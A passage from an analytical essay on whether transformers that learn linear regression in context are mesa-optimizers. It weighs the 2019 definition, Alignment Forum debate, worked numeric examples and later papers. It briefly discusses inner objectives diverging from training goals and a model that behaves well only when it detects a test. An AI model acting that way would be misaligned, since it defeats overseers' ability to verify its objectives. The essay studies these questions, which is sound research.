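| Procedure | What it improves step by step | Search, as in the 2019 definition? | Solves a constructed objective, as in the 2023 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps of gradient descent | An estimate of the weights | Yes, if the network represents the loss | Yes |
| Iterative Newton's method | An estimate of a matrix inverse | Yes, but for an inverse | Yes |
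| Least-squares formula | Nothing | No | Yes, if using a formula counts as optimization |
| Similarity-weighted sum of labels | Nothing | No | Only if we describe it as a gradient step |

The boundary is less sharp than even this table makes it look. Newton's method, applied directly to squared error, divides the slope of the loss by its curvature. In the one-dimensional example, starting from zero, it divides 15 by 5 and reaches 3 in a single step, as the formula does. An optimizer and a formula can thus carry out the same arithmetic, and no further fact about the network would make one name correct and the other wrong.

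The second step of the argument fails, but that leaves the main question open. A network that doesn't run gradient descent could still contain an optimizer, and a network could find the least-squares solution without containing one. By the 2019 definition, the answer depends on whether the network produces candidate solutions and improves them as it computes.

### Whether gradient descent is a search

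Hubinger and colleagues explicitly count learning algorithms as optimizers because such algorithms search through possible parameters and improve them. Several steps of gradient descent in a transformer's activations would qualify for the same reason. A single step from zero is a much weaker case, since it has nothing to improve on and is identical to a similarity-weighted sum of the labels. The evidence for gradient descent is best in single-layer networks, which take only one such step and so look least like a search.

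*Selection vs Control*, a reply to the 2019 paper, objects that the paper's definition covers only one kind of optimization, selection. Roughly, selection means comparing options and keeping a good one, while control means steering a single course of events, as a thermostat does when it responds to the temperature. The reply argues that restricting mesa-optimization to selection "isn't obviously right".

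Gradient descent on regression resembles both search and control. It looks for a good weight vector among many, but it holds only one estimate at a time and corrects it in proportion to the remaining error, rather like a thermostat. A broader definition of "optimizer" that included control would make it easier to call a transformer one, but it would also include thermostats, so the label would give less reason to worry.

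### The dispute over fixed objectives

Users of the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, disagreed mainly about whether a transformer represents its objective when they discussed von Oswald and colleagues' first paper. LawrenceC had summarised the paper in a post titled *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. In a comment, davidad called the results "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". LawrenceC thought earlier work had already shown mesa-optimization and was more interested in the mechanism, which seemed to be something like gradient descent.

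Another commenter objected that an optimizer is worrying only if it evaluates the consequences of its outputs in the real world. LawrenceC replied with the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, which doesn't require this. Under it, a network that runs gradient descent on squared error is a mesa-optimizer even if it is harmless, because gradient descent is an optimization algorithm and squared error is an objective.

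nostalgebraist objected that the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, and that these transformers don't have one. They compute one fixed function, the derivative of squared error, and can't differentiate any other function they receive, so nobody could give them another loss to minimise. In a comment quoted in the post, nostalgebraist argued that the word "optimizer" is "vacuous" unless it requires some ability to take on a new objective, because any program maximises *some* function. Hubinger and colleagues had made much the same point about the behavioral objective of a bottle cap.

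The hand-built layer would need a different computation to take a step on average absolute error instead of squared error. In the one-dimensional example, with a query of 4, one step on squared error gives a prediction of $30\eta$. With absolute error, each example changes the weight by the same amount per unit of input, however large its error, so the prediction becomes $\frac{\eta}{2}(4 + 8) = 6\eta$. To compute this, the layer would have to replace the labels 3 and 6 with their signs. Linear attention computes its values by multiplying tokens by a matrix, which cannot turn every number into its sign.

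The network never computes the squared error either. Its label slots hold the remaining errors, which are the derivatives of that loss with respect to the predictions. A strict reading of the 2019 definition therefore seems to exclude the network.

LawrenceC thought it sensible to require that an optimizer be retargetable, but wasn't sure how to apply the requirement. Would a network qualify if its prompt could switch it between three different losses? What if switching required changing one of its internal parameters? And how much of a circuit could someone change before it became a different circuit? LawrenceC suspected there might be no clear cutoff.

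The hand-built network supports that suspicion, because its objective isn't completely fixed. If we flip the sign of the number that scales the update in each layer, the network takes steps that increase the squared error. With $\eta = 0.32$, the implicit weight goes to $-2.4$ and then to $-6.72$, away from the correct value of 3. By contrast, flipping the sign of the least-squares formula gives $-3$, which neither minimises nor maximises the error.

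A network like this has a little of what nostalgebraist asked for. Someone can reverse its objective, or change the labels to move the point it optimizes toward. But it can't be given a different kind of objective. It can only fit lines by squared error, so it is far from a system that could apply its abilities to whatever goal training happened to produce.

Nostalgebraist also argued that if in-context learning in a language model involves working out the objective from the prompt, a circuit for one fixed loss can't explain it. If the model instead takes gradient steps on a fixed objective, such as its own next-token loss, the regression results could be relevant. Blaine made the related point that a question about the capital of Germany doesn't look like something gradient descent could solve until someone has turned it into a mathematical problem, and that translation might be the most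 interesting part.

### Fitting a prompt and having a goal about the world

If a transformer runs gradient descent on squared error and represents that objective, its "goal" is to find weights that fit the pairs in the prompt. That objective doesn't depend on anything outside the prompt or anything that happens after the prediction, so it doesn't favour influencing anyone or avoiding correction. Getting the user to ask easier questions, for example, wouldn't lower the loss, because the examples are already fixed.

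A network with a goal about the world would score its outputs by their expected effects, which would require a model of what those outputs cause. The regression construction has neither the goal nor the model. Improving its least-squares solver, even to perfection, would not create them or make the solver more dangerous.

The inner and outer objectives can still differ, even in regression. The inner objective is error on the examples in the prompt, while the outer objective is error on the query. If the hidden weight is 2 and noise changes the only label from 2 to 2.5, a weight of 2.5 fits the prompt perfectly but gets the next query wrong. This is ordinary overfitting, which has standard remedies.

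Von Oswald and colleagues' sequence experiments contain a more interesting mismatch, although they don't present it as one. They trained transformers to predict sequences, then tested them on regression prompts of the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The networks improved as they read more examples, so what they had learned could transfer to a new task. But they kept predicting as if each item determined the next, so they predicted each label from its input, as intended, and also tried to predict each new input from the previous label, which is impossible because the two are unrelated.

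The earlier one-dimensional example, written as a sequence, is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4. The intended pairs are $1 \to 3$ and $2 \to 6$, which give a weight of 3 and a prediction of 12. Fitting every neighbouring pair adds $3 \to 2$ and $6 \to 4$, and least squares gives a weight of $45/50 = 0.9$ and a prediction of 3.6. When the researchers put a specially tuned separator token between the examples, the networks' predictions improved considerably.

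This resembles the maze with red doors. "Predict each item from the one before" was the right objective during training, and the networks kept it when the task changed. But von Oswald and colleagues got a similar error curve by applying ordinary least squares, which uses a formula without searching, to the same neighbouring pairs. A system can therefore apply the wrong objective in a new situation without being an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

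Hubinger and colleagues were ultimately concerned about a system that pushes consistently towards an unsafe objective. They assumed that internal search would be enough to produce one, but noted that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient. The regression networks give a reason to doubt that it is sufficient, and the neighbouring pairs suggest that at least a mild form of the problem can occur without it.

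### What the regression results do establish

Before these results, a sceptic could argue that training was unlikely to produce an optimization algorithm in a network's weights, because such an algorithm would be too intricate or inefficient to compete with simpler methods. One commenter in the forum discussion said the regression results neutralise this argument. The commenter accepted that these optimizers only fit their data, and that someone could still argue that training doesn't favour optimizers with goals about the world.

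I think this is the best argument for the results, and most of the objections above don't weaken it. Networks that apply one layer several times are better evidence than the single linear layer, because training gave them weights that repeatedly reduce the remaining error. The single linear layer could hardly have learned anything else. The argument holds whether we call the procedure gradient descent or a second-order method.

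The case has limits, however. Hubinger and colleagues had already cited two papers showing that recurrent neural networks, an older architecture, could learn optimization algorithms. They also predicted that mesa-optimization in the systems of their time would probably require a setup designed to produce it. Regression training is such a setup, because every prompt is a small learning problem. Blaine had hoped for an *accidental* mesa-optimizer. The sequence experiments come somewhat closer, because their networks trained only to predict the next vector, but every sequence still came from a hidden rule that the network had to estimate.

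Hubinger and colleagues also offered a simple model of when training should favour inner optimization. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spread them over $N$ situations that each need different behaviour, or spend $f(x)$ of them on a network that supplies $x$ bits itself in any situation it meets. Each situation then receives a total of

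$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If every bit the network supplies takes 50 bits of training, this equals $P/N + x(1 - 50/N)$, so inner optimization helps once there are more than 50 situations. Regression training draws a new hidden weight vector for every prompt, which makes $N$ practically unlimited. Networks trained on too few distinct tasks failed to learn a general method, which also fits the model.

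But the model doesn't distinguish search from calculation. The least-squares formula narrows all possible weight vectors down to one, so it supplies as many bits as a search that reaches the same answer. Varied tasks are therefore a reason to expect networks that work out their answers when they receive the input, whether or not they do it by searching.

The regression networks could be most useful as test cases. Researchers who want to detect optimizers inside large models need to test their methods on small models whose workings they already know. Blaine's first reaction to the 2022 paper was that people interested in mesa-optimizers finally had "something to poke at".

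### How later work uses the results

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often describe the regression findings in words that blur the difference between matching an algorithm's outputs and matching its steps. One such word is "emulation" in *Context Collapse* (2026), which lists "gradient descent emulation" as one theory of in-context learning. In this theory, transformers perform internal updates analogous to gradient descent. The paper supports it partly with Akyürek and colleagues' finding that transformers' outputs align closely with those of known algorithms.

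*When Context Sticks* (2026) studies interference between examples in a prompt. Building on findings from the constructions and the trained regression networks, it treats the transformer as "a learned inner-loop optimizer". This is harmless as a way to generate experiments, but as a description of what a transformer is, it would need evidence from the particular network under study. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) extends the claim to mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that suits quantities such as probabilities.

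People who discuss risk tend to start from the 2019 paper and picture a different kind of optimizer. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces a mesa-optimizer as a model that might search for a good answer by planning, and notes that next-word prediction could produce one too. It stresses that the model's objective has to agree with the training loss only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues feared something much closer to planning than to line-fitting, so evidence of planning inside a network would bear on their worry far more directly than another regression result.

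*Institutional AI* (2026) describes mesa-optimization as learned models becoming internal optimizers whose objectives diverge from their training goals, which makes misalignment part of the term's meaning. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether a mesa-optimizer's objective would match the base objective, and treated that as a separate problem. Anyone who combines the narrower usage with davidad's comment could conclude that researchers have already found misaligned optimizers in small transformers, but neither davidad nor von Oswald and colleagues claimed this.

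Safety testing of language models also faces the difficulty of inferring internals from outputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite record of behaviour may not identify a model's underlying objective if the model can respond to cues about the conditions it is in. In regression, two algorithms agree on familiar prompts because both are accurate, whereas a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would agree with an aligned one for a more troubling reason. In both cases, more of the same tests wouldn't tell the two apart.

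One way to avoid the problem is to make a weaker claim. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) analyses a trained classifier's incentives "as if it were an optimizer" and explicitly declines to call it a mesa-optimizer. That kind of analysis can be judged by how well it predicts the classifier's behaviour, whether or not any search takes place inside.
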